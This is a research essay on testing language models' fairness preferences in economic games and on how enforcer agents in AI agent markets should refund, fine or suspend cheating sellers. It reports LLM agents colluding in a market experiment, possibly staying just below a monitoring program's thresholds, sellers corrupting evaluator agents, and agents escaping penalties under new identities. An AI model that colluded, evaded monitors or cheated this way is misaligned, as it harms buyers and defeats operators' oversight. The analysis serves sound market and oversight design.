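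A single game gives much less information than the range of prices and impact ratios that Wu and colleagues used. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) fitted two inequality weights, α and β, and a noise term, *s*, to language models' offers in a dictator game. They conclude that most of the models dislike inequality more than people typically do. But the offers their equation predicts depend only on (2β − 1)/*s* and (1 + 2α)/*s*, and two ratios can't determine three numbers. A model with β = 1, α = 0.5 and *s* = 0.3 would make the same offers as one with β = 1.5, α = 1.5 and *s* = 0.6, so the comparison with people is unreliable.

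Varying the price of intervening can solve this problem if the agent responds to the price. DeepSeek's V3 hardly did in Liu and colleagues' experiment. For such a model, weights expressed in terms of that price would be meaningless, though the experimenter could still compare the weights with one another.

### When a model recognises the game

Cook and colleagues tested ten models with publicly available weights: Mistral 7B v0.3, Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2, three versions of Microsoft's Phi 4, Google's Gemma 3, AllenAI's OLMo 2, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. They tested no GPT or Claude models. In their version of the dictator game, if the recipient rejected an offer, the allocator kept everything. Yet Phi 4's stated reasons for offering 40% included that people commonly accept such offers. That is a good reason in the ultimatum game, where rejection costs the allocator money, but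 not in this game.

The researchers then masked the game by presenting the same payoffs as a currency sale, a rent reduction or a foreign-exchange trade. Offering nothing was still the most profitable choice. Most, but not all, allocations shifted towards self-interest. The table gives the paper's regression estimates for small sums with no request for an explanation.

| Model | Offer as the allocator | Rent cut advised to a landlord | Discount on currency for an acquaintance |
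|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 54% | 22% | 39% |
| Phi 4 | 45% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 44% | 23% | 16% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 47% | 26% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 13% | 0% |

The models' written reasoning suggests that masking worked partly by making them less likely to draw on the academic literature. But the masks also changed the social situation. A landlord who charges the market rent has not received a windfall to share with the tenant, so a smaller offer may be a sensible response to a different relationship. To test the effect of recognition alone, researchers should keep the same kind of unfairness in the masked stories. For example, two contractors could divide a fee, or two research groups could divide computer time.

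Small additions to a prompt can matter just as much. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 44% as the allocator but recommended about 1% as the allocator's adviser. Cook and colleagues attribute the difference to the change of perspective, but only the adviser's prompt included a statement that the allocator's objective was to get as many points as possible.

Changing the payoffs so that the familiar answer becomes wrong is a better test than asking a model whether it recognises the game, because Bin Tareaf found that the model's reply to that question predicted none of the behaviour measured. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs in an ultimatum game by giving recipients 40 points for rejecting an offer. Only one of the twelve models, the one with reasoning training, then rejected offers below 40 and accepted the rest. The intervention with no effect serves the same purpose here.

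### Wording and points

An agent may appear to prefer an action only because of its label. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models cooperated almost every time when the options were labeled "Cooperate" and "Defect", but gave mixed answers when the same options were labeled "Circle" and "Square". Most trials should therefore describe what an action does, such as "lower A's balance by 30". A smaller set can use the words "punish" and "compensate" to measure their effect.

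Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) give a more general test of wording in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*. They wrote 40 descriptions of each game, all with the same payoffs, and fitted a model of behaviour to some of them. They then measured how far its results on another description differed from those of a model fitted directly to that description, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The average distance was 0.052 for choices between lotteries but 0.525 for the dictator game. This suggests that results about fairness carry over poorly from one wording to another, at least in the four small or older models behind these averages. The distance is a worst-case measure, so 0.525 does not mean that half the choices changed. The proposed experiment should likewise fit its weights on some scenarios and test them on others.

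Rewarding a model with points raises a separate problem, because the model cannot spend them. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) omits payment on the grounds that models need no incentive. But payoff size can affect play. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found frequent defection when payoffs were very small, and in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) most models' strategies changed as payoffs grew.

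The experimenter can make the units useful by giving the agent a later task in which it must spend them on searches or computing time. If the agent still ignores how many units it spends on intervening, this cannot be because the units are worthless. But an agent that saves its units may be keeping them for its user's task, so saving them would not show that it is selfish.

### How many choices the test needs

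Suppose an agent's interventions are really 60% compensation and 40% punishment. The experimenter wants an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent choices this takes is:

n = [1.96√(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84√(0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

Only trials in which the agent intervenes count towards the 194. If the agent makes no change half the time, the experiment needs 388 trials. Estimating the preference separately at each of the four unequal splits takes four times as many.

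Repeated answers to one prompt are not like answers from different people. In Bin Tareaf's experiment, the model Qwen3-8B cooperated in every round of all 30 runs of the basic Prisoner's Dilemma. Thirty identical runs say little more than one about how it would respond to another prompt. If each scenario yields *m* interventions, and choices within a scenario have a correlation of ρ, the experiment needs this many scenarios:

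194 × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

With ten interventions per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the test would need 107 scenarios and 1,070 interventions. Even with unlimited repetition, it would need at least 97 scenarios. It is more efficient to write 194 distinct scenarios and use each once, repeating a few to measure consistency. Changing only the names in a story does not create a distinct scenario.

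The result applies only to the model tested, no matter how many scenarios the test includes. Average cooperation among Bin Tareaf's twelve models ranged from 0% to 100%.

### A matched dispute with tools

A second task would test whether an agent's choices in the game predict its actions. The agent manages a computing service for other AI agents. Two clients have earned 100 credits together. One has taken 80 of them, and the other complains. The agent has 50 credits and tools to read the log, spend 10 credits to remove 30 from the first client, spend 10 to give 30 to the second, or close the case. The amounts match a trial in the game, and the order of the tools varies.

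The experimenter records which tools the agent uses, since its actions may differ from what it says it would do. An agent may close the case because it misread the log rather than because it prefers that response. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) separates an agent's beliefs about its situation from its preferences and from the process that turns both into an action. The experimenter can check the agent's beliefs by asking it afterwards how many credits each client had taken.

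The weights from the game then predict the agent's action in each dispute. The game is a useful guide to action if its weights predict new disputes almost as well as weights fitted to other disputes do. It is not useful if its weights do no better than always guessing the agent's most common action. Both tasks must allow the agent to do nothing. In Mahajan and colleagues' study, letting models give neutral answers when ranking values raised the correlation between one model's rankings and its choices in dilemmas from about 0.2 to 0.7. Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas too reduced the correlation to around zero or below for many models.

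A later version could let the manager move credits from one client to the other, as real administrators often can. The matched version omits this option because the game has no equivalent.

### Stable preferences and effects of wording

An agent can change its answer when a question is reworded and still have a stable preference. Bin Tareaf distinguishes changes in form, such as reordering options or turning a sentence into a table, from changes in content, such as describing an action as exploitative. An agent may have good reason to treat theft differently from an ungenerous gift, but it has no good reason to treat an option differently because it comes first. Changes in content significantly affected behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons, and changes in form did so in 8 of 71.

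| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| One response leads in most new scenarios, in every option order and under different labels | A stable preference |
| The agent also switches responses at similar prices in different wordings | A stable preference with weights that researchers can measure |
| The agent always compensates, except when compensation has no effect | A stable rule, though its choices cannot determine exact weights |
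| The leading response changes with option order or equivalent labels | An effect of wording |
| The preference changes when the division was accidental or the money was earned | Possibly a stable preference that depends on the circumstances |
| The preference is stable in games but does not predict tool use | A preference confined to games |

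## Should AI systems that police other agents repair harm or punish it?

In an online market for AI agents, a buying agent pays 100 credits for a cleaned set of sales records, and the selling agent delivers an empty file. An enforcer agent (an AI system that monitors other agents and responds to violations) checks the order, the payment and the file, and concludes that the seller cheated. Unlike the observers in the experiments, this enforcer spends no money of its own and will see thousands more cases. The market's operator decides which tools the enforcer has and when it may use them, so the enforcer's own preference matters less than which response serves the market's users.

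Agents have begun to discuss such cases. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, reproduces a February 2026 post about sellers who take payment and never deliver. The agent that wrote it proposed a contract that would hold the payment. In a dispute, arbitrators who had put up collateral would divide the money.

### The enforcer's tools

Holding the payment until delivery is called escrow. If the file is empty, the enforcer returns the 100 credits to the buyer, and the seller loses only a payment it hadn't earned. Nobody can sue an agent in court, so *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes running escrow through smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically. In its example, the contract pays an agent for a computation once the agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished.

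Few purchases come with such a proof, so somebody has to judge whether sales records are clean. Some payment systems give this job to another agent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, describes how a seller could corrupt that evaluator. The seller might bribe it, secretly run it, flood the pool of evaluators with fake identities, or rig the assignment so that its own evaluator gets the case. Proposed defences include selecting evaluators at random and requiring deposits that they lose for misconduct.

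Escrow can't help once the seller has the money, or if the bad data has cost the buyer more than the price. A shared compensation fund, paid for by a small fee on every sale, could cover these losses even if the enforcer never finds out who caused them. With restitution, the seller or its owner pays instead, so the enforcer has to identify them and collect the money.

A deposit makes the money easier to collect. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that an agent put down a deposit before it starts a task. The work counts as good unless the customer challenges it within a set period and posts a bond of the same size. If an automatic check cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides whether the agent keeps its deposit.

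The remaining tools affect the seller's future sales. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest that agents could carry digitally signed certificates of their past conduct, which an authority could revoke, and that a market could expel agents that break its rules. A lower reputation warns later buyers, and suspension keeps the seller away from them, but neither compensates the cheated buyer.

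| Tool | Who pays | Who benefits | What the enforcer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund from escrow | The seller, who loses the sale | The buyer | That the delivery failed |
| Compensation fund | Everyone who pays the fee | The buyer | That the buyer suffered a loss |
| Restitution | The seller or its owner | The buyer | Who caused the loss and how to collect from them |
| Forfeited deposit | Whoever put up the deposit | The buyer or the fund, depending on the rules | That the seller broke a rule the deposit covers |
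| Lower reputation | The seller, through lost sales | Future buyers | Which identity broke the rule |
| Suspension | The seller, and customers who relied on it | Future buyers | Whether the seller is likely to cheat again and could return under another name |

Banks and online shops have long used several of these tools for people, but many have only been proposed for agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour by agents as less mature.

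### Repair and the cost of mistakes

The most direct argument for repair is that punishing the seller leaves the buyer 100 credits short. Repair can also stop harm from spreading. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment. If a hijacked agent is sending messages that infect other agents, withdrawing the messages protects agents that haven't read them yet. When harm can't be undone, such as an injury caused by a robot, Chan and colleagues suggest preventing the action or compensating the victim.

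Repair also does less damage when the enforcer is wrong. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 sellers in a market cheat every buyer, and the enforcer checks one sale by each seller. If it catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly accuses 1% of the honest sellers, it accuses 180 cheats and 98 honest sellers, so more than a third of those it accuses are innocent.

| Response to every finding | Loss to each innocent seller | Loss to all 98 |
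|---|---|---|
| The fund pays the buyer 100 | 0 | 0 |
| The seller refunds 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| The seller refunds 100 and pays a fine of 100 | 200 | 19,600 |
| Suspension that costs the seller 2,000 in earnings | 2,000 | 196,000 |

If a finding is false and the fund pays, the fund loses 9,800 credits to buyers who had no claim. Fee payers share that loss, and the enforcer can correct it by moving the money back, but it can't give a suspended seller back a month of trade.

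Suspension may still be justified despite its errors if cheats would otherwise do enough harm. If the accused include 180 cheats and 98 innocent sellers, suspending them all costs the innocent sellers 196,000 credits. To outweigh this loss, suspending a cheat must prevent about 1,090 credits of harm on average, or 11 more sales like the first.

The legal scholar Randy Barnett made a similar argument about criminal courts in *Restitution* (1977). He argued that more severe sanctions require more elaborate safeguards against error, which makes justice slow. He also proposed three verdicts. A guilty defendant would repay the victim and cover the costs of the case. If the charge was not proven, neither side would pay the other. If the defendant was found not guilty, the enforcement agency would compensate them. In an agent market, this last rule would give the operator a reason to avoid weak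 accusations.

However, refunds create a reason to lie that suspension doesn't. A buyer who received perfectly good records can claim that the file was empty and keep both the records and the money if the enforcer believes the claim. Suppose such a lie wins a 100-credit refund 20% of the time, for an average gain of 20 credits. If buyers forfeit a bond when their complaints fail, the bond must exceed 25 credits to make lying unprofitable, because a liar would lose it 80% of the time. With a 25-credit bond, a cheated buyer whose complaint has a 90% chance of success would still expect to gain 87.5 credits by complaining. The bond of equal size in *Intelligent AI Delegation* would discourage lies more strongly, but it could shut out honest buyers with little money to spare.

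### Sellers who keep the money

If a fund repays the buyer and nobody pursues the seller, the seller is 100 credits better off and has no financial reason to stop. The buyer also has less reason to check whom it deals with. Chan and colleagues note that rollbacks could create this moral hazard, since developers may build weaker safeguards and users may watch their agents less closely if somebody else covers the losses. They suggest borrowing from insurance by charging a premium or making users cover part of each loss.

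Making users share the loss encourages care, but it doesn't stop a buyer and seller from colluding. Suppose one person owns both. The buyer pays the seller 100 credits, the seller delivers nothing, and the fund gives the buyer 100. The owner gains 100 credits at the fund's expense. If the fund covers 80% of losses, the owner still makes 80 each time, and software could stage thousands of these thefts a day.

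Restitution removes the profit from a staged theft, because the owner would only be moving money between two accounts. Barnett used this point to argue against state compensation for victims of crime, since victim and offender have almost nothing to gain by colluding if the offender pays. The buyer also needn't wait for the seller's money. In Barnett's scheme, an insurer pays the victim at once and takes over the claim against the offender. A market's fund could do the same, and would then lose money on staged thefts only when it failed to collect from the seller.

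Like an unfair allocator, a seller that only has to return the money when caught can still profit if some of its thefts go undetected. Barnett would also charge offenders for the cost of catching and trying them. If that cost were 20 credits, a seller that stole 100 would owe 120 when caught. If the enforcer caught 90% of thefts, the seller would pay 108 on average, which is more than it stole. If the enforcer caught only half, the seller would pay 60 on average and still profit.

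Barnett replies that the certainty of a sanction may matter more than its severity, and that victims who expect repayment are more likely to report crimes. Even if more crimes occurred, Barnett would still favour restitution, because its purpose is to do justice to victims rather than to suppress crime. These arguments are less persuasive for a market. Many buyers won't notice when a seller delivers slightly worse data than it promised, so they won't report the loss or get a refund. People who use the market would presumably also prefer not to be cheated in the first place.

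### The agent, its owner and its copies

An agent usually has no money of its own, so a fine falls on whoever funds its account. The fine can still improve the agent's behaviour if the owner retrains it, changes its instructions or stops using it in response. The agent might also adjust by itself if it is told about the fine and takes its owner's losses into account.

Charging the owner works best when the owner could have prevented the harm. Tomašev and colleagues list several other possible causes, including a fault in the underlying model, bad input data, an attack by another agent, and unplanned interactions between agents. Depending on the case, the creator, the deployer (who puts the agent into service) or the user may be responsible. Suppose a third agent hijacked the seller and made it send the empty file. The buyer has lost just as much, but fining the seller's owner would deter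 the hijacker only if the owner could recover the money from the hijacker. Repair can therefore start before anyone knows the cause, but a fair penalty usually depends on knowing it.

Agents are also easy to copy and rename. Suppose a market suspends sellers after two upheld complaints, a new identity costs 5 credits, and the market can't recover stolen money. An owner can cheat two buyers out of 100 credits each, pay 5 credits to return under another name, and make 195 credits per identity. A deposit of 200 credits per identity, forfeited on suspension, would remove the profit, but it would also tie up 200 credits for every honest newcomer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies the same weakness in reputation systems, which need persistent identities so that agents can't escape a bad record by starting again.

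Chan and colleagues propose binding agents to a legal identity, such as that of a person or company. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and release it only when needed, so the owner could stay anonymous in ordinary trade. Each running copy could also carry its own ID, linked to the agent that created it, so that an agent couldn't avoid responsibility by splitting a harmful task among helpers. But a leak could expose owners, and someone who steals an ID could leave an innocent owner with the penalty.

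Some agents will never register. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) tested a way to trace them afterwards by planting distinctive content, called canaries, for the agent to pick up. The company that provides the agent can then search its records for the canary and identify the account. In tests with real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when owners weren't trying to hide. To trace owners who are hiding, the researchers built canaries into the meaning of the text. These survive paraphrasing and are hard to filter out without making the agent worse at its task. The method needs the provider's cooperation, so it offers little help with an agent that someone runs on their own computer.

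Copying can also make enforcement more useful. If the seller delivered an empty file because of a fault in its model, every copy is likely to have the same fault. Suspending one copy achieves little, but investigating the fault could lead to a repair for all of them.

### Do agents respond to penalties?

The best test of penalties among agents involves collusion rather than theft. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), two language-model agents ran competing firms that sold the same two goods. In each round, the agents chose how much of each good to sell. They couldn't talk to each other, but they could avoid competing by each leaving one good to the other.

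The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the agents tried to make a profit. In the second, their instructions also banned collusion. In the third, a program looked for signs of collusion and responded with a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension. Firms that returned to competition could regain good standing and earn credits that reduced their fines.

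| Conditions | Runs with severe collusion | Average collusion score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% | 1.82 |

Enforcement lowered the average score in all six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including each model with a copy of itself. The written ban made little difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. These results are good evidence that language-model agents can respond to penalties, at least when the rules are public and a program applies them consistently.

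The experiment is weaker evidence that the threat of a fine is enough. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, so most agents did not stay within the rules from the start. Agents also received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover, which may have helped as much as the fines. The collusion score measures how concentrated the market is and how far each firm specialises, which are two of the signs the program checked for. The researchers acknowledge that the agents may partly have learned to stay below the program's thresholds.

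The route that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call restorative returns offenders to good standing but gave nothing to customers who had paid too much. The experiment therefore compares penalties with no penalties and can't show whether repairing the harm would have worked better or worse.

Penalties failed in another experiment, in which agents imposed them on one another. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* reports that the option to punish raised people's final contributions to a common fund by about 12 tokens out of a possible 20. Among language-model agents, contributions fell slightly, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens depending on the model. Most of these agents tended to punish generous members, which may explain the difference. The program in the market experiment instead fined firms that showed signs of collusion. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but together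 they suggest that a market shouldn't leave enforcement to the agents trading in it.

In such group games, punishing also costs the punisher, as *Corrupted by Reasoning* notes, so each agent has a reason to leave it to others. A market can avoid this by paying for enforcement out of its fees. But it should not let the enforcer keep the fines, because the enforcer would then have a reason to penalise the innocent, like the punishers who received a bonus in one of the human experiments.

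### Who deserves to suffer?

So far, the reasons for penalties have all been about preventing future harm. Retributivism holds instead that wrongdoers should suffer in proportion to their wrongdoing because they deserve it, whether or not their suffering prevents anything. On this view, a seller deserves punishment only if it is culpable, which usually means it intended the harm or was reckless or grossly negligent.

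In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, the philosopher John Danaher (2016) argues that robots probably lack the mental and moral capacities needed to meet this condition, even when they cause harm by themselves. Their makers may not be culpable either, because a system that learns can behave in ways that no one intended or could foresee, and responsibility may be spread thinly across a large team. Yet people will still want someone to blame, a mismatch Danaher calls the retribution gap.

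Compensation has a similar gap, but Danaher thinks the law can fill it more easily. Strict liability can make a company pay for harm without proof of fault, and an insurance fund can pay when no company is liable. In the agent market, the buyer can get its money back for a loss even if nobody deserves punishment for it.

A retributivist might reply that there is no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher accepts this as a point about retributivist theory but thinks the unmet desire for blame is still dangerous, because people may turn on a scapegoat. Letting them blame the robot would not help either, because manufacturers could then design robots that attract blame and so avoid it themselves. Another proposal is to hold a company's senior managers responsible for its robots, as armies hold commanders responsible for their troops. Danaher thinks this might work if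 the rule is clear in advance, though it may conflict with people's intuitions about blame.

Much of this debate concerns physical harm. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses the objection that if a military robot caused harm, there might be nobody appropriate to punish. A dishonest AI seller is often a simpler case. If its owner told it to deliver empty files, the owner is culpable and can appropriately be punished. The difficulty arises when an owner asks only for higher profits and the agent discovers cheating by itself. A market could still suspend that agent, because suspension can protect buyers whether or not the agent deserves punishment.

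Barnett rejects punishment as the purpose of justice, even for human offenders. Barnett argues that deterrence requires only that the public believe the defendant is guilty, and that it sets no inherent limit on how severe the punishment may be. Barnett therefore treats a crime as a debt to the victim. In pure restitution, the offender repays the loss and the costs of the case. In punitive restitution, the payment is also meant to hurt, for example by charging rich and poor offenders the same number of days' income. In *Justice of Restitution*, Barnett (1980) later based the theory on victims' rights, separate from both retribution and crime prevention.

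One objection is that rich offenders could pay and keep offending. A large company might treat refunds to cheated buyers as a cost of doing business, much as the parents in the day-care study may have treated the fine as a price. Barnett answers that justice requires equal treatment of victims, who have lost the same amount whether the offender is rich or poor. That supports equal refunds, but equal refunds would not protect the market from a company that can afford to keep cheating.

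In *Punishment as Restitution*, Holmgren (1983) argues that crime harms the wider community as well as the victim, so the community may also claim restitution. This would justify a further payment without appealing to desert. In a market, one dishonest seller can lead every buyer to spend more on checking deliveries. A payment into the shared fund could be restitution for that cost, although the cost would be difficult to estimate. Ferrara (1982) also tried to combine punishment and restitution in *Retribution and Restitution*.

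Restorative justice involves more than repayment. In *Retributive and restorative justice*, Wenzel, Okimoto and colleagues (2008) describe two ways to restore a sense of justice after someone breaks a rule. Retributive justice does it by punishing the offender, which addresses concerns about status and power, while restorative justice does it by having both sides reaffirm the values they share. Wenzel and colleagues propose that people's choice between the two depends on whether they see the offender as sharing an identity with them.

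An automatic refund does not reaffirm any values, and it is unclear what values two agents could reaffirm. They could exchange apologies, but the four models in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment apologised every time they exploited an opponent, so an apology would reveal little about which sellers will behave better. The process makes more sense for the people behind the agents, especially if they belong to the same company or profession and expect to keep working together. Strangers whose agents meet once to trade a file have less of a relationship to restore.

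### Restitution first, exclusion for repeated offences

Refunds protect the buyer and exclusion protects later buyers, so a market could use both in sequence. After a first finding against a seller, the seller would repay the buyer and cover the cost of the case. After repeated findings, the market would suspend the seller and, if it could identify the owner, the owner's other agents.

Waiting for a second finding greatly reduces mistakes. In the earlier example, the enforcer accused 180 cheats and 98 innocent sellers after checking one sale each. If it checks a second sale by every seller and its errors are independent, it will accuse 162 cheats twice but only about one innocent seller. Waiting gives each cheat another chance to steal, but refunds cover much of that loss when the enforcer detects the theft.

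This only works if the mistakes are independent. An enforcer that misreads a particular file format will accuse the same innocent seller every time, so a different evaluator should handle the second case. The rule should also account for how many sales the seller makes. With a 1% error rate, an honest seller that makes 200 sales has about a 60% chance of being falsely accused at least twice. A limit based on the share of sales with upheld complaints would be fairer to busy sellers than a fixed number.

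Forgiving first offences has a weakness too. A seller could build a good record with a hundred small, honest sales, then take 50,000 credits for one large order and disappear. Exclusion comes too late, and a deposit of 200 credits covers almost none of the loss. So the deposit should grow with the value of the seller's unfinished orders, or escrow should hold the payment until the buyer checks the delivery. For high-value or irreversible deals, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that the agent get approval from the person or company it acts for before it commits.

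*Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes a payment system that combines several of these tools. Escrow holds the seller's fee, and for insured jobs the seller also puts up collateral. After an evaluator judges the result, the system settles the fee, returns or takes the collateral, and pays any valid insurance claim. The seller loses its collateral only for failures that the agreement penalises, such as an unauthorised transfer. An honest seller whose work falls short can therefore lose its fee without losing its collateral.

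Speed is another reason to separate repair from punishment. A dishonest agent can resell stolen data within seconds, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that contesting or cancelling a deal happens only at human speed. Tomašev and colleagues propose a system in which automated overseers flag suspicious activity, a second automated stage can freeze an account or transaction while it gathers evidence, and human experts handle the most complex or serious cases. Under such a system, the enforcer could freeze the 100 credits immediately and refund them after a simple check, but leave the decision to exclude an agent permanently to a person.

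The reasoning behind this sequence is stronger than the evidence for it. The warnings, fines and suspensions in the collusion experiment also became more severe with repeated violations, and they worked, but none of the money went to victims and no firm could return under a new name. A market that repays victims and lets owners create new agents could produce quite different behaviour, including false complaints and staged thefts, which the two firms in that experiment could not attempt.
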